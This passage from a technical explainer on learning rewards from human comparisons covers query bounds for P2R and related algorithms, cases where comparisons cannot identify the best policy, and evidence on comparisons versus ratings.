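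By contrast, developers of language models usually fit a complete reward model before reinforcement learning starts, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues object that this works only if a good dataset already exists. Without one, the learner would have to visit every relevant part of the environment to collect trajectories for comparison, which is at least as hard as the original learning problem. In P2R, the reinforcement learning algorithm already explores as part of learning, and the judge sees only the trajectories that the algorithm collects.

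The explore-first algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* needs no such dataset, but to choose what to explore, it must search for two policies whose average features differ as much as possible in the directions where it has the least data. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that this kind of search is intractable even when the states fit in a small table. P2R with UCBVI-BF avoids this search and runs efficiently.

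### Comparisons of whole trajectories

UCBVI-BF and GOLF both require a numeric reward after every step, so P2R works with them only if the judge compares single steps. Comparisons of whole deliveries would leave credit assignment unsolved, because the functions in B could match on total reward and still differ on how much each step contributed.

P2R supplies the missing numbers but not the missing per-step feedback, so for whole trajectories it needs an algorithm that already learns from one score per episode. Wang and colleagues use OMLE (optimistic maximum likelihood estimation), which keeps every model of the environment that fits the observed trajectories well and runs the policy with the highest value under any of them. Their Proposition 7 gives a query count of about d³/(α²ε²). Chen and colleagues start from their own algorithm for trajectory scores, replace its squared error with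 a logistic loss, and get the same sample complexity guarantee for comparisons as for scores.

### The price of a flat link

Comparing whole trajectories also makes α much smaller. For the logistic curve and ten steps, 1/α is the constant κ from the first section, about 22,000. The factor 1/α² is therefore about 5 × 10⁸, compared with 26 for single steps. With ten features and ε = 1, the bound in Proposition 7 is 5 × 10¹¹ human answers. The number of episodes doesn't change, because all of P2R's extra questions to the judge are about already recorded trajectories.

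A less decisive judge would improve this bound. If the rewards counted a tenth as much in the judge's decisions (β = 0.1), the curve would be far from flat at a difference of 10, and 1/α² would fall to about 2,600. A decisive judge helps when rewards are similar, so the enormous factor comes from comparing trajectories of very different quality.

P2R does this systematically, because its reference comes from a random policy and never changes. Suppose the reference has a total reward of 1, and the learner must distinguish a trajectory worth 8 from one worth 9. They beat the reference with probabilities of 0.9991 and 0.9997, so the learner needs about 15,000 answers for each trajectory before the difference reaches two standard errors. If it compared the two trajectories directly, the better one would win with probability 0.73, and about 15 answers would be enough. Wang and colleagues suspect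 that α could be replaced by a local measure of the slope, which would weaken the exponential dependence on H.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence by improving the opponent during learning. In its setting, a language model answers a prompt, and R_max is the range of possible rewards. The algorithm first trains a policy to beat a fixed opponent as often as possible. Even if the opponent is poor, the trained policy's reward is higher by at least a constant amount, because a policy that wins clearly more than half the time must have a higher reward. This policy then becomes the next opponent. After about R_max rounds, the opponent is good enough for the comparisons to fall on the steep part of the curve. If a response beats its opponent by at most 1 in reward, its reward shortfall from the best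 response is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability, so the learner can measure progress in wins without an exponential factor.

The number of samples grows with R_max⁷ instead of exponentially. At R_max = 10 this is 10⁷, which is smaller than P2R's 5 × 10⁸ but much larger than e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than e^R_max only when R_max is above about 21. Chen, Chen and colleagues prove the bound for whole responses to a single prompt and leave open the case of decisions over many steps. They also tested the choice of opponent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When both responses came from the current model, the trained model beat the original 91% of the time after three rounds. When one response always came from the original model, the trained model won 89% of the time, and the rewards of its responses changed little between the second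 and third rounds. This fits the theory, since a model learns little from comparisons it nearly always wins.

Other algorithms for multi-step problems also use a moving opponent. Wu and Sun compare a trajectory from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, and ask the judge only if reward functions drawn at random from the plausible ones differ enough on the pair. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also compare consecutive policies. With linear rewards, their regret after T rounds is of order √(κd³T), so they need about κd³/ε² comparisons to bring the average regret per round down to ε. P2R's bound contains κ² instead, so a flat link increases the number of comparisons far less here, though the increase is still exponential in the range. However, their algorithm solves a new reinforcement learning problem in every round, while P2R runs its algorithm once.

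They also criticise earlier work, including P2R, for not choosing which trajectories to compare. P2R decides whether to request a comparison, but the underlying algorithm supplies one trajectory and the other is fixed. A second version of their method collects a batch of trajectory pairs and sends the judge only the most informative ones.

The details of a method can easily reintroduce the exponential factor. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measure regret in win probabilities, as Chen, Chen and colleagues do, and add a bonus for responses that past comparisons cover poorly. In their theory, the bonus is inversely proportional to the smallest slope of the link function, which may be exponentially small, so the bonus may be exponentially large. When they implement the method, they instead set the bonus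 size from the typical uncertainty of past comparisons.

### Fewer answers through P-OMLE and rankings

According to Wang and colleagues, P2R needs many queries because it treats the underlying algorithm as a black box, so they also modify OMLE directly. The new algorithm, P-OMLE, never converts comparisons into numeric labels. In each round it runs an optimistic policy and asks the judge once whether the new trajectory is better than a fixed reference. It then keeps the reward functions that make all the answers so far nearly as likely as the best-fitting one does.

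| Method | Episodes | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| P2R with UCBVI-BF, single steps | H³SA/ε² | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) |
| P2R with GOLF, single steps | d_BE·H⁴·log\|F\|/ε² | d_BE·d²H²/(α²ε²) |
| P2R with OMLE, whole trajectories | H²·d_P·log\|P\|/ε² + Hd/ε | d³/(α²ε²) |
| P-OMLE, whole trajectories | H²·d_P·log\|P\|/ε² + H²d·log\|R\|/(α²ε²) | same as episodes |

*Upper bounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for one exploration policy per round. Here d_P measures how hard the transitions are to learn, and |P| and |R| are the numbers of candidate transition models and reward functions.*

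The explicit dependence on d falls from cubic to linear, but P-OMLE's bound also includes log|R|, which is roughly d for linear rewards, and an extra factor of H². With ten steps, its bound is therefore lower only when there are more than about 100 features. The number of answers P-OMLE needs also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn, unlike the number for P2R with OMLE.

The flat link now also increases the number of episodes. P-OMLE needs a new trajectory for every answer, so the factor 1/α² appears in both columns, and at a range of 10 it would dominate the episode count. Wang and colleagues describe the number of episodes as basically the same as before, which is true only if α is not too small.

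A judge can also give more information per query by ranking K trajectories at once. Wang and colleagues assume the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge picks first place with probabilities proportional to exp(η·r(τ)), then picks each later place from the remaining trajectories in the same way. Here η plays the role of β, and K = 2 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Within one ranking, the outcomes for pairs that share no trajectory are independent. P2R can therefore submit K/2 copies of τ and K/2 copies of τ0 and get K/2 independent comparisons from one ranking. This divides the number of queries by about K, provided K is at most m.

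Wang and colleagues doubt that this would work with people, because they think one person is unlikely to rank the same two items many times independently. They suggest that the saving may be an artefact of the model.

The same doubt applies to P2R with ordinary comparisons, because step 5 asks the judge the same question m times. In the example with 100 state-action pairs, m is about 260,000. A person who has just decided that taking the lift is worse than ringing the bell will probably give the same answer the next time, so repeating the question adds almost no information about the size of the difference. The learner could ask 260,000 different people, but the theorem would then require them all to share one reward function, with their answers differing only by chance. P-OMLE doesn't rely on repetition, since it asks about each new trajectory only once.

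## When comparisons cannot identify the best policy

P2R needs a known link function with no flat stretches. Wang and colleagues justify this requirement with two small decision problems. In each, the learner knows the environment perfectly and can ask for any number of comparisons, but still cannot tell which policy is best. A learner who saw the numeric rewards could identify it by taking an average.

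Both problems have three end states, s1, s2 and s3. The learner makes one decision, between a safe action that always leads to s2 and a risky action that leads to either s1 or s3 at random. The judge compares episodes only by their end states, and prefers s1 to s2 and s2 to s3.

### A judge who never errs

Suppose the judge always picks the trajectory with the higher reward, so the link function jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. The risky action leads to s1 half the time and to s3 half the time. Two reward functions fit every answer the judge could give:

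| | s1 | s2 | s3 | Value of risky action | Value of safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Second reward function | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | 0 |

The safe action is better under the first function, and the risky action is better under the second. Asking more questions can't show which function is right, because both predict the same answer to every question.

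The comparisons show only that s2 is better than s3 and worse than s1, not by how much. Choosing the wrong action can therefore lose nearly half the difference between the best and worst outcomes. This happens with the risky action if s2 is almost as good as s1, and with the safe action if s2 is almost as bad as s3.

The parcel robot has the same problem. If the lift were worth 0.52 instead of 0.6, the six possible deliveries would still rank in the same order, and so would the six single steps. A judge who never errs would therefore give the same answers, whether comparing deliveries or steps. But the best lift policy would be worth 1.17 instead of 1.25, so the stairs, at 1.20, would become the better choice.

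This can happen only because the lift leads to a random place. If transitions are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, each deterministic policy produces exactly one trajectory. The policy with the highest-ranked trajectory is then optimal, and the learner doesn't need to know how much better that trajectory is than the others. With random transitions, the learner has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss, and a ranking doesn't show how large either one is.

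### How errors reveal the size of a difference

A judge who sometimes errs can be more useful than one who never does. With the logistic link and β = 1, s1 beats s2 in 62% of comparisons under the first reward function and 73% under the second, so the learner can tell which function is right by counting wins. The table shows how many of these comparisons the learner needs before the two predicted win rates are two standard errors apart.

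| Judge | s1 beats s2, first function | s1 beats s2, second function | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 62% | 73% | about 80 |
| β = 5 | 92% | 99.3% | about 60 |
| β = 10 | 99.3% | 99.995% | about 600 |
| β = 20 | 99.995% | nearly 100% | about 90,000 |
| Never errs | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

A judge who never errs is therefore the extreme case of the flat link that made P2R's query bound so large. For this judge, α would be zero and the bound on the number of answers would be infinite. The impossibility result shows that no algorithm could avoid this problem.

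*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of a reward function different kinds of feedback can determine, given unlimited data. Comparisons with logistic errors determine the rewards on all reachable transitions, except for a constant added to every trajectory and shifts of reward between steps that cancel out over an episode. Neither affects which policy is best. Comparisons without errors leave more reward functions possible, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that they are not enough to identify the best policy in stochastic environments. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states the corresponding positive result, that comparisons completely determine the optimal policy if the judge sees every state and the link is logistic with a known scale.

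This guarantee depends on why the judge errs. The frequency of errors has to reflect the difference in reward, and the learner has to know how the two are related. A person who repeats earlier answers doesn't meet this condition.

### An unknown link function

In the other problem, the judge does make mistakes, but the learner doesn't know the link function. The learner observes that s1 beats s2 with probability 0.7, s2 beats s3 with probability 0.8, and s1 beats s3 with probability 0.903. The logistic curve fits these probabilities if the rewards of s1, s2 and s3 are 0.847, 0 and −1.386.

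A different curve fits the same probabilities equally well. It equals ½ + x for differences x from 0 to 0.3, then continues in a straight line with a slope of 0.516. Its value at −x is one minus its value at x. With this curve, the rewards are 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The differences of 0.2 and 0.3 give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, and the difference of 0.5 gives 0.8 + 0.516 × 0.2 = 0.903.

Wang and colleagues then let the risky action lead to s1 with probability 0.39 and to s3 with probability 0.61, and write that it is optimal under the first set of rewards and the safe action under the second. These numbers contain a mistake. With them, the risky action is worth about −0.515 or −0.105, so the safe action is better in both cases. The example works if the two probabilities are swapped:

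| Probability of s1 | Value with logistic curve | Value with other curve | Value of safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (as printed) | −0.515 | −0.105 | 0 |
| 0.61 (swapped) | −0.024 | +0.005 | 0 |

Now the safe action is optimal under the logistic curve and the risky action is optimal under the other curve, the reverse of the printed claim. The same holds for any probability of s1 between 0.600 and about 0.621, so the lemma itself is correct.

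The wrong choice loses only about 1% of the difference in reward between s1 and s3, because the two curves are similar. The loss can be larger when the curves are less similar. A curve that rises steeply, almost levels off and then rises again could produce the same three probabilities from rewards of 0.1, 0 and −0.9. If the risky action led to s1 three times in four, it would be worth +0.29 with the logistic curve and −0.15 with this one. Choosing by the wrong curve would then lose about 13 to 15% of the difference between s1 and s3, whichever curve was right.

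Even when the curve is unknown, the learner knows more than the order of the outcomes. If the curve always rises and is symmetric, s2 must be further from s3 than from s1, because it beats s3 more often than it loses to s1. A fifty-fifty chance of s1 or s3 is therefore worse than s2, whatever the curve. The ambiguity is most serious when there are few outcomes, because more outcomes would narrow the possibilities further. For example, if a long chain of outcomes led from s1 down to s3, each beating the next equally often, the learner would know that all the steps were equally large and could count them.

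If the learner knows that the curve is logistic but doesn't know β, which measures how decisive the judge is, its estimated rewards are all off by the same factor. This error alone doesn't change the order of the policies.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists call a utility function ordinal if only the order of its values has meaning. Any transformation that preserves the order, such as replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 100, describes the same preferences. In a cardinal utility function, the differences between values also have meaning, so only adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant preserves the preferences. Expected reward requires cardinal utility, because replacing 3 with 100 can change which policy has the higher average.

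John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the classic way to obtain cardinal utility, which is to ask about lotteries, or random draws from several outcomes. Let s1 be worth 1 and s3 be worth 0. If a person is indifferent between s2 and a lottery that gives s1 with probability p and s3 otherwise, then s2 is worth p. In the problem with the judge who never errs, s2 is worth ⅔ under the first reward function and ⅓ under the second, so asking the judge to compare s2 with the fifty-fifty lottery would distinguish the two reward functions.

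*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives similar examples, in which two reward functions produce the same preferences but different best actions. It attributes the failures that occur with random transitions to the lack of preferences over lotteries of trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove that such preferences are sufficient, since they determine the reward up to a positive factor and the harmless changes described above, even if the judge never errs.

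In practice, the learner could show the judge several trajectories from each policy. If it shows two episodes of the risky action and two of the safe one, the judge who never errs picks the pair with the higher average reward. When one risky episode ends in s1 and the other in s3, their average is −0.25 under the first reward function and +0.25 under the second. The risky pair wins a quarter of the time under the first function and three quarters of the time under the second, whereas a single risky episode compared with a single safe one wins half the time under both.

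Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, give an algorithm that uses such comparisons when the link function is unknown. In each round, it makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and runs both versions. The judge compares batches of D trajectories from the two versions by average reward, N times. If the new version wins the majority, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change; otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. This requires only finding out which policy is better, not by how much. The link function must be smooth, symmetric and increasing, with a positive slope at zero.

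The guarantee is weaker than P2R's. The algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, which may not be the best policy overall. The smallest difference in value that can be reliably detected from the judge's answers is also at most of order H/√D, where H is the number of steps and D is the number of trajectories in a batch. Under this bound, detecting a difference of 0.5 with ten steps requires batches of about 400 trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be unable to judge the average of a large batch.

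In experiments with simulated robots, simulated judges compared single trajectories. A rival method that assumes a logistic link scored 1,734 on a running task when the judges used a logistic link and 1,346 when they used a linear one. Sign-SZPO scored 1,589 and 1,542 in the same two cases. The robots moved almost deterministically, so the experiment tests how the methods handle a wrong link function but hardly tests how they handle random transitions.

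### Trade-offs between prompts

A language model can face the same problem without random transitions, because it has to answer many prompts. A ranking of the possible answers to each prompt would be enough if training could improve each answer separately, but a change that improves one answer may make another worse.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model. Suppose training can produce only two models, which differ on two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to the first prompt and model B to the second. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm chooses the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

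The theorem assumes that preferences over models satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the set of feasible models is restricted, and that the labels contain no errors. It therefore addresses the case of the judge who never errs, and does not rule out learning from errors that follow a known link function.

Whitfill and Slocum have separate objections to the Bradley–Terry model. Their strongest is that win rates may not reflect how much an improvement matters. For example, people will almost always prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and almost always prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two win rates are nearly equal because both differences are easy to see, although the second improvement matters far more. Their objection that datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair of answers is less convincing, since algorithms such as P-OMLE can combine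 single comparisons of many different trajectories if their rewards are related.

Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If a given amount of money is always worth the same to a person, and the stated amounts are accurate and cover all answers, a reward function fitted to them leads to the most preferred model. They collected about 25,000 such judgments from five people, who agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a separate test set.

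They then compared training on these amounts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. In one test, people also said which model they preferred overall in pairs that differed on three prompts. Training on payments favoured a preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments favoured a preferred model in 92% and DPO in 33%. Comparisons were enough for most of these choices, but were much less reliable when the sizes of the improvements changed the answer.

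Asking people to compare whole models would avoid the problem, but it was practical here only because the test was simplified. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose chatbots.

### Many judges with different rewards

Even with a known link function, comparisons may not identify the best policy if the judges have different reward functions and the goal is to maximize their average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, unless the link is linear, the overall win probability does not determine which of two answers has the higher average reward.

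Suppose 70% of judges prefer answer A by 1 and 30% prefer answer B by 5. With the logistic link, A wins 51.4% of comparisons, although B is better by 0.8 on average. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.055 would produce the same win rate. Each comparison comes from a randomly drawn judge, and the logistic curve flattens at large differences, so the minority's strong preferences are underweighted in the win rate. With a linear link, the win rate would reflect the average preference.

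The possible loss grows as the judges become more decisive, which corresponds to a larger β. If there are at least three answers and each judge's rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for large β the best answer's average reward can be about β times that of the answer standard Bradley–Terry reward learning chooses. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, no method that gets one comparison from each judge can guarantee a factor below about β/2.

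Two comparisons per judge can provide the missing information under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. If each judge in the example compared A and B twice, with independent errors, the two answers would agree 72% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the uniform one. Asking judges to choose the best of three options can also help, as can recording how long they take to decide, since response times may indicate how strong a preference is.

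## When people supply the feedback: inaccurate ratings against comparisons

The argument that comparisons carry less information depends on numeric rewards being exact or correct on average, as all of them have been so far. Ratings from people may be neither. One rater never gives full marks, another uses only the two ends of the scale, and a third rates the same item differently a week later.

Random fluctuations average out, but a distorted scale doesn't. Suppose a person rates the parcel robot's deliveries out of 10 and compresses the upper part of the scale:

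| Delivery | True reward | Accurate rating | Distorted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, then ringing in the front hall | 1.6 | 8 | 9 |
| Stairs, then ringing | 1.2 | 6 | 8 |
| Lift, then leaving the parcel in the corridor | 0.9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Average for the best lift policy | 1.25 | 6.25 | 7 |

The rater ranks the three deliveries correctly. But the lift policy leads at random to either the best or the worst of them, and its average rating is 7, below the 8 for the stairs. A learner that averages these ratings chooses the stairs, and collecting more ratings only makes that choice more certain.

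The order alone wouldn't identify the better policy either. Comparisons can identify it if the judge's error rates depend on the true rewards, as the previous section showed. If the error rates depend on the distorted scale instead, the learner recovers that scale.

### Error rates on seven tasks

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers. Some workers, chosen at random, answered every question with a number, while the others saw the same questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer. To measure errors the same way in both groups, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted a tie as half an error.

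The figures in the table come from the extended version of the paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so "error" for these tasks means the rate at which workers disagreed.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
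| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of a tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had the lower error in six tasks, though often only slightly. The first version of the paper reported a much larger advantage for comparisons in the distance task, with an error of 17% against 46%. It also reported a small advantage for them in the tagline task, which the second version reverses.

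The times are medians for a whole task, and workers may have fewer answers to give when questions are grouped into pairs. If the ten photographs in the age task made five pairs, workers spent about 6 seconds on each comparison and 7 on each rating, so comparisons may save little time per answer.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by mentally rating each one and subtracting. If people did, direct comparisons would be no more accurate than comparisons derived from ratings.

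### How accurate comparisons have to be

A lower error rate doesn't show which format is better, because ratings also contain information about how much items differ in quality. Shah and colleagues therefore model both formats. In the rating model, an item of quality w gets the rating w plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c. In the comparison model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, a person reports the sign of the difference in quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_o. This is a comparison oracle whose link function is the cumulative normal curve Φ instead of the logistic curve.

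They then compare the minimax risk, which is the worst-case squared error of the best possible estimator. With n answers spread evenly over d items, the risk per item is exactly dσ_c²/n for ratings. For comparisons it lies between

0.0008·v·dσ_o²/n and (5/v²)·dσ_o²/n, where v = Φ(2B/σ_o)·(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o))

and B is the largest possible size of an item's quality. Both risks are proportional to d/n, so the choice of format depends only on the two noise levels and B, however many items or answers there are.

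The theorem's constants are too loose to locate the threshold. With B = σ_o = 1, it proves comparisons better only if σ_c is above about 100, and ratings better only if σ_c is below about 0.004. For many items of nearly equal quality, with every pair compared equally often, a direct calculation shows that comparisons are more accurate if σ_o is less than about 1.13σ_c. Someone who subtracted two private ratings would have σ_o = 1.41σ_c, so for comparisons to be more accurate, people must judge differences at least 1.25 times as precisely as that. If all pairs within a task are treated as equally far apart, the error rates in the table imply that circles and piano notes meet this requirement, spelling is borderline, and ages and distances do not meet it.

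The researchers also estimated the true values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, and repeated this 100 times. For piano notes, the squared error was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with ratings. For spelling, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 and 0.350. Both results fit the rough calculation. For distances, comparisons did far better, with 0.168 against 0.330, but this result is doubtful. The ranking estimated from ratings had a correlation of only 0.085 with the true ranking, so about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. That agrees with the error rate in the first version of the paper but is hard to reconcile with the 20% in the second, although both versions report the same correlation.

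### Newer measurements

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measures how well annotators agree when they judge aesthetic quality through comparisons and through ratings. Individual rankings correlated with the group consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Annotators used the five-point rating scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of 1s and 5s from 10% to 81%. Generosity alone can't explain the lower agreement on ratings, because a rank correlation ignores it. Ties may explain part of it, since someone who gives mostly 1s and 5s leaves many items unranked relative to each other. Annotators also declared ties in comparisons, at rates from zero to 26%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

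Agreement is also easy to overstate. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight annotators judged which of two captions fitted an image better. Any two annotators agreed on 95% of pairs on average, and the majority matched the reference ratings every time. But in many pairs, the captions had very different reference ratings, so they were easy to tell apart. A learner mostly needs judgments on pairs whose ratings are close.

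Some kinds of rating take more effort to give than others. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons. But the Mechanical Turk workers had to estimate a frequency or a percentage, which takes more thought than a thumbs up.

### Learning from distorted ratings

According to *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), most published findings favour comparisons, and it identifies only one contrary argument, by Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah. Shah also worked on the Mechanical Turk experiments. In *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (2020), Wang and Shah let each rater distort the scale arbitrarily, as long as the ratings keep the right order. They prove that a method that uses the ratings can still give better estimates than any method that uses only the ranking.

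For example, suppose a good and a bad item go to two raters at random, one item each. The generous rater would give them 90 and 80, and the harsh one 20 and 10. With only rankings, the learner would have to guess, because neither rater sees both items. With ratings, it sees either 90 for the good item and 10 for the bad one, or 20 for the good item and 80 for the bad one. The gap is larger when the good item gets the higher rating. A learner that picks the higher-rated item with probability ½ + gap/200 is therefore right 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, or 55% on average.

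This result concerns the ranking contained in a set of ratings. It doesn't contradict the crowdsourcing results, because people who compare two items directly may judge them more accurately. *The Benefits of Diversity* treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, so one model covers both kinds of answer. It describes a simple setting in which splitting a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons gives more accurate scores than spending it all on one of them.

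### How biased ratings slow learning down

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, ask whether rating bias could explain why comparisons have worked so well in practice. Their learner has a fixed dataset and must choose one action in each state. An action with true reward r gets the rating h(r, ε), where ε is Gaussian noise. The average rating h̄(r) must rise with r, but may otherwise distort the scale. Because each action's reward is fixed rather than random, the action with the highest average rating is also the best one. Distortion can make this action harder to find but, unlike in the parcel robot example, can't make a different action look best on average.

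In Ji and colleagues' main example, a reward of r gets an average rating of r², so a reward of 0.1 gets an average rating of only 0.01. With n ratings, the learner knows an average rating to within about 1/√n. Undoing the square near zero turns an error of x into an error of √x, so the error in the reward is about n^(−1/4). LCB, a standard algorithm, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each action's average rating and picks the action with the highest result. They prove that its expected shortfall from the best policy can also be of order n^(−1/4), even if the dataset covers all actions evenly. Halving the shortfall then takes 16 times as many ratings.

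The result can be worse if the dataset covers only the best policy's actions well. A few extreme ratings can then give a rarely rated action a very high average. If the noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian, LCB's usual penalty is too small to correct for this, and the algorithm can lose a constant share of the reward even with a very large dataset. A learner who knows the exact distribution of the noise can avoid this constant loss by setting a larger penalty, but the slow n^(−1/4) rate remains.

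Ji and colleagues assume that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards. A method that fits the rewards by maximum likelihood and then evaluates each policy pessimistically has a shortfall of order n^(−1/2), so halving the shortfall takes only four times as much data.

One reason for caution about this contrast is that the lower bounds apply only to LCB. In the r² example, the noise is also proportional to r², so an action worth 0 always gets a rating of exactly 0. A learner that looked at individual ratings could tell it from an action worth 0.1 almost immediately, but LCB gives both actions a penalty based on the largest possible noise.

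The bound for comparisons also contains a large constant, which grows exponentially with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. With 100 pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 22,000. If we ignore the other constants, the bound falls below n^(−1/4) only after about 10²¹ samples. Much of this constant probably comes from a loose proof, since the logistic curve stays fairly steep when rewards differ by at most 1.

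### When comparisons are biased too

Ji and colleagues then test their own explanation by giving comparisons the same bias. The judge still follows the Bradley–Terry model, but with the distorted rewards h̄(r) in place of the true ones. For a choice between two actions with distorted rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of a rating's noise, here simply added to the average. Ratings would thus need fewer samples whenever σ is at most 2. The constant looks too favourable to ratings. For two nearly equal actions, the signal-to-noise calculation from the section on single choices gives a ratio of about σ², which puts the threshold at 1. This hardly affects the conclusion, because ratings that stay between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

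The advantage in their theory therefore comes from the assumption that comparisons are unbiased. Ji and colleagues accept this, and infer from the practical success of comparisons that people's comparisons are probably less biased than their ratings. That inference is weak, since systems such as InstructGPT could have succeeded for other reasons. The crowdsourcing experiments don't settle the matter either, because they show that people often order items more accurately when comparing them directly, but not that the frequency of their errors follows the true differences in reward.

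With lotteries, biased comparisons can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the judge of the parcel robot values the three deliveries at 1.8, 1.6 and 1.0, the distorted ratings divided by 5. A learner with the correct link function recovers the differences between these values, so it ranks the lift policy, which averages 1.4, below the stairs at 1.6.

### Several imperfect judges

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* calculates how much such errors add to regret when M sources, such as annotators or automated judges, label every comparison. In each of K episodes, the learner runs its policy and a fixed reference policy, and every source marks one of the two trajectories as better. Let p* be the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the learner's trajectory, and p the probability that a given source does. For each source, the sum of the gaps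 |p − p*| over all episodes must not exceed a deviation budget ω. Regret is the total shortfall in p* over all episodes.

If rewards are linear in d features and the learner knows the transitions, the paper's algorithm has regret of order d√(K/M) + dω, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger, so the upper bound's dependence on K, M and ω is optimal.

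The √(K/M) part of the lower bound comes from a bandit problem where each choice produces M independent answers. For the ω part, suppose there are two actions, and the ideal judge prefers one to the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and the other with probability ½. Every source answers by tossing a fair coin. This deviates from the ideal judge by at most ω/K per episode, which is within the budget, but the answers contain no information about which action is better. The learner therefore picks the worse action half the time on average and has a regret of ω/2, however many sources it asks.

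Ignoring the deviations can lead to much higher regret. An algorithm that pools all labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, up to the maximum of K. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 100, the lower bound is of order 100, while the pooling algorithm's regret could be of order 10,000, the maximum. The paper's algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons on which the plausible reward functions still differ strongly, because biased answers there would distort the estimate most. It needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and its guarantee fails if that limit is too low.

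Additive dependence on ω helps only if the deviations are rare or fade over time. The distorted judge of the parcel robot deviates in every episode. When the stairs policy is the reference, the win probability in each comparison with the best lift policy is off by about 0.06 on average, so the budget over 10,000 episodes would have to be at least 600. The learner would stay with the stairs and lose about 0.012 in win probability per episode for as long as it runs. Adding judges with the same distortion wouldn't help, because averaging removes only their independent errors.

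If the transitions are unknown, the regret bound has another term that grows like √K and doesn't shrink as M increases. All M sources label the same pair of trajectories, so adding sources gives the learner more feedback about rewards but no more observations of how the environment behaves.

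## One label per episode: how credit reaches individual steps

With an unbiased label for a whole trajectory, the learner still has to work out how much each step contributed, which is the credit assignment problem. P2R doesn't solve this problem, so it needs an algorithm that can already learn from one score per episode. Such algorithms can work because a trajectory's score is usually the sum of its steps' rewards, and a learner that sees enough different sums can work out the individual rewards.

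### Credit assignment as regression

Suppose an episode has two steps with two actions each: A or B at the first step, then C or D at the second. The trajectory AC scores 1.2, AD scores 0.7 and BC scores 0.9. AC and AD differ only in their second action, so C is worth 0.5 more than D. The learner can therefore infer that BD must score 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 without trying it.

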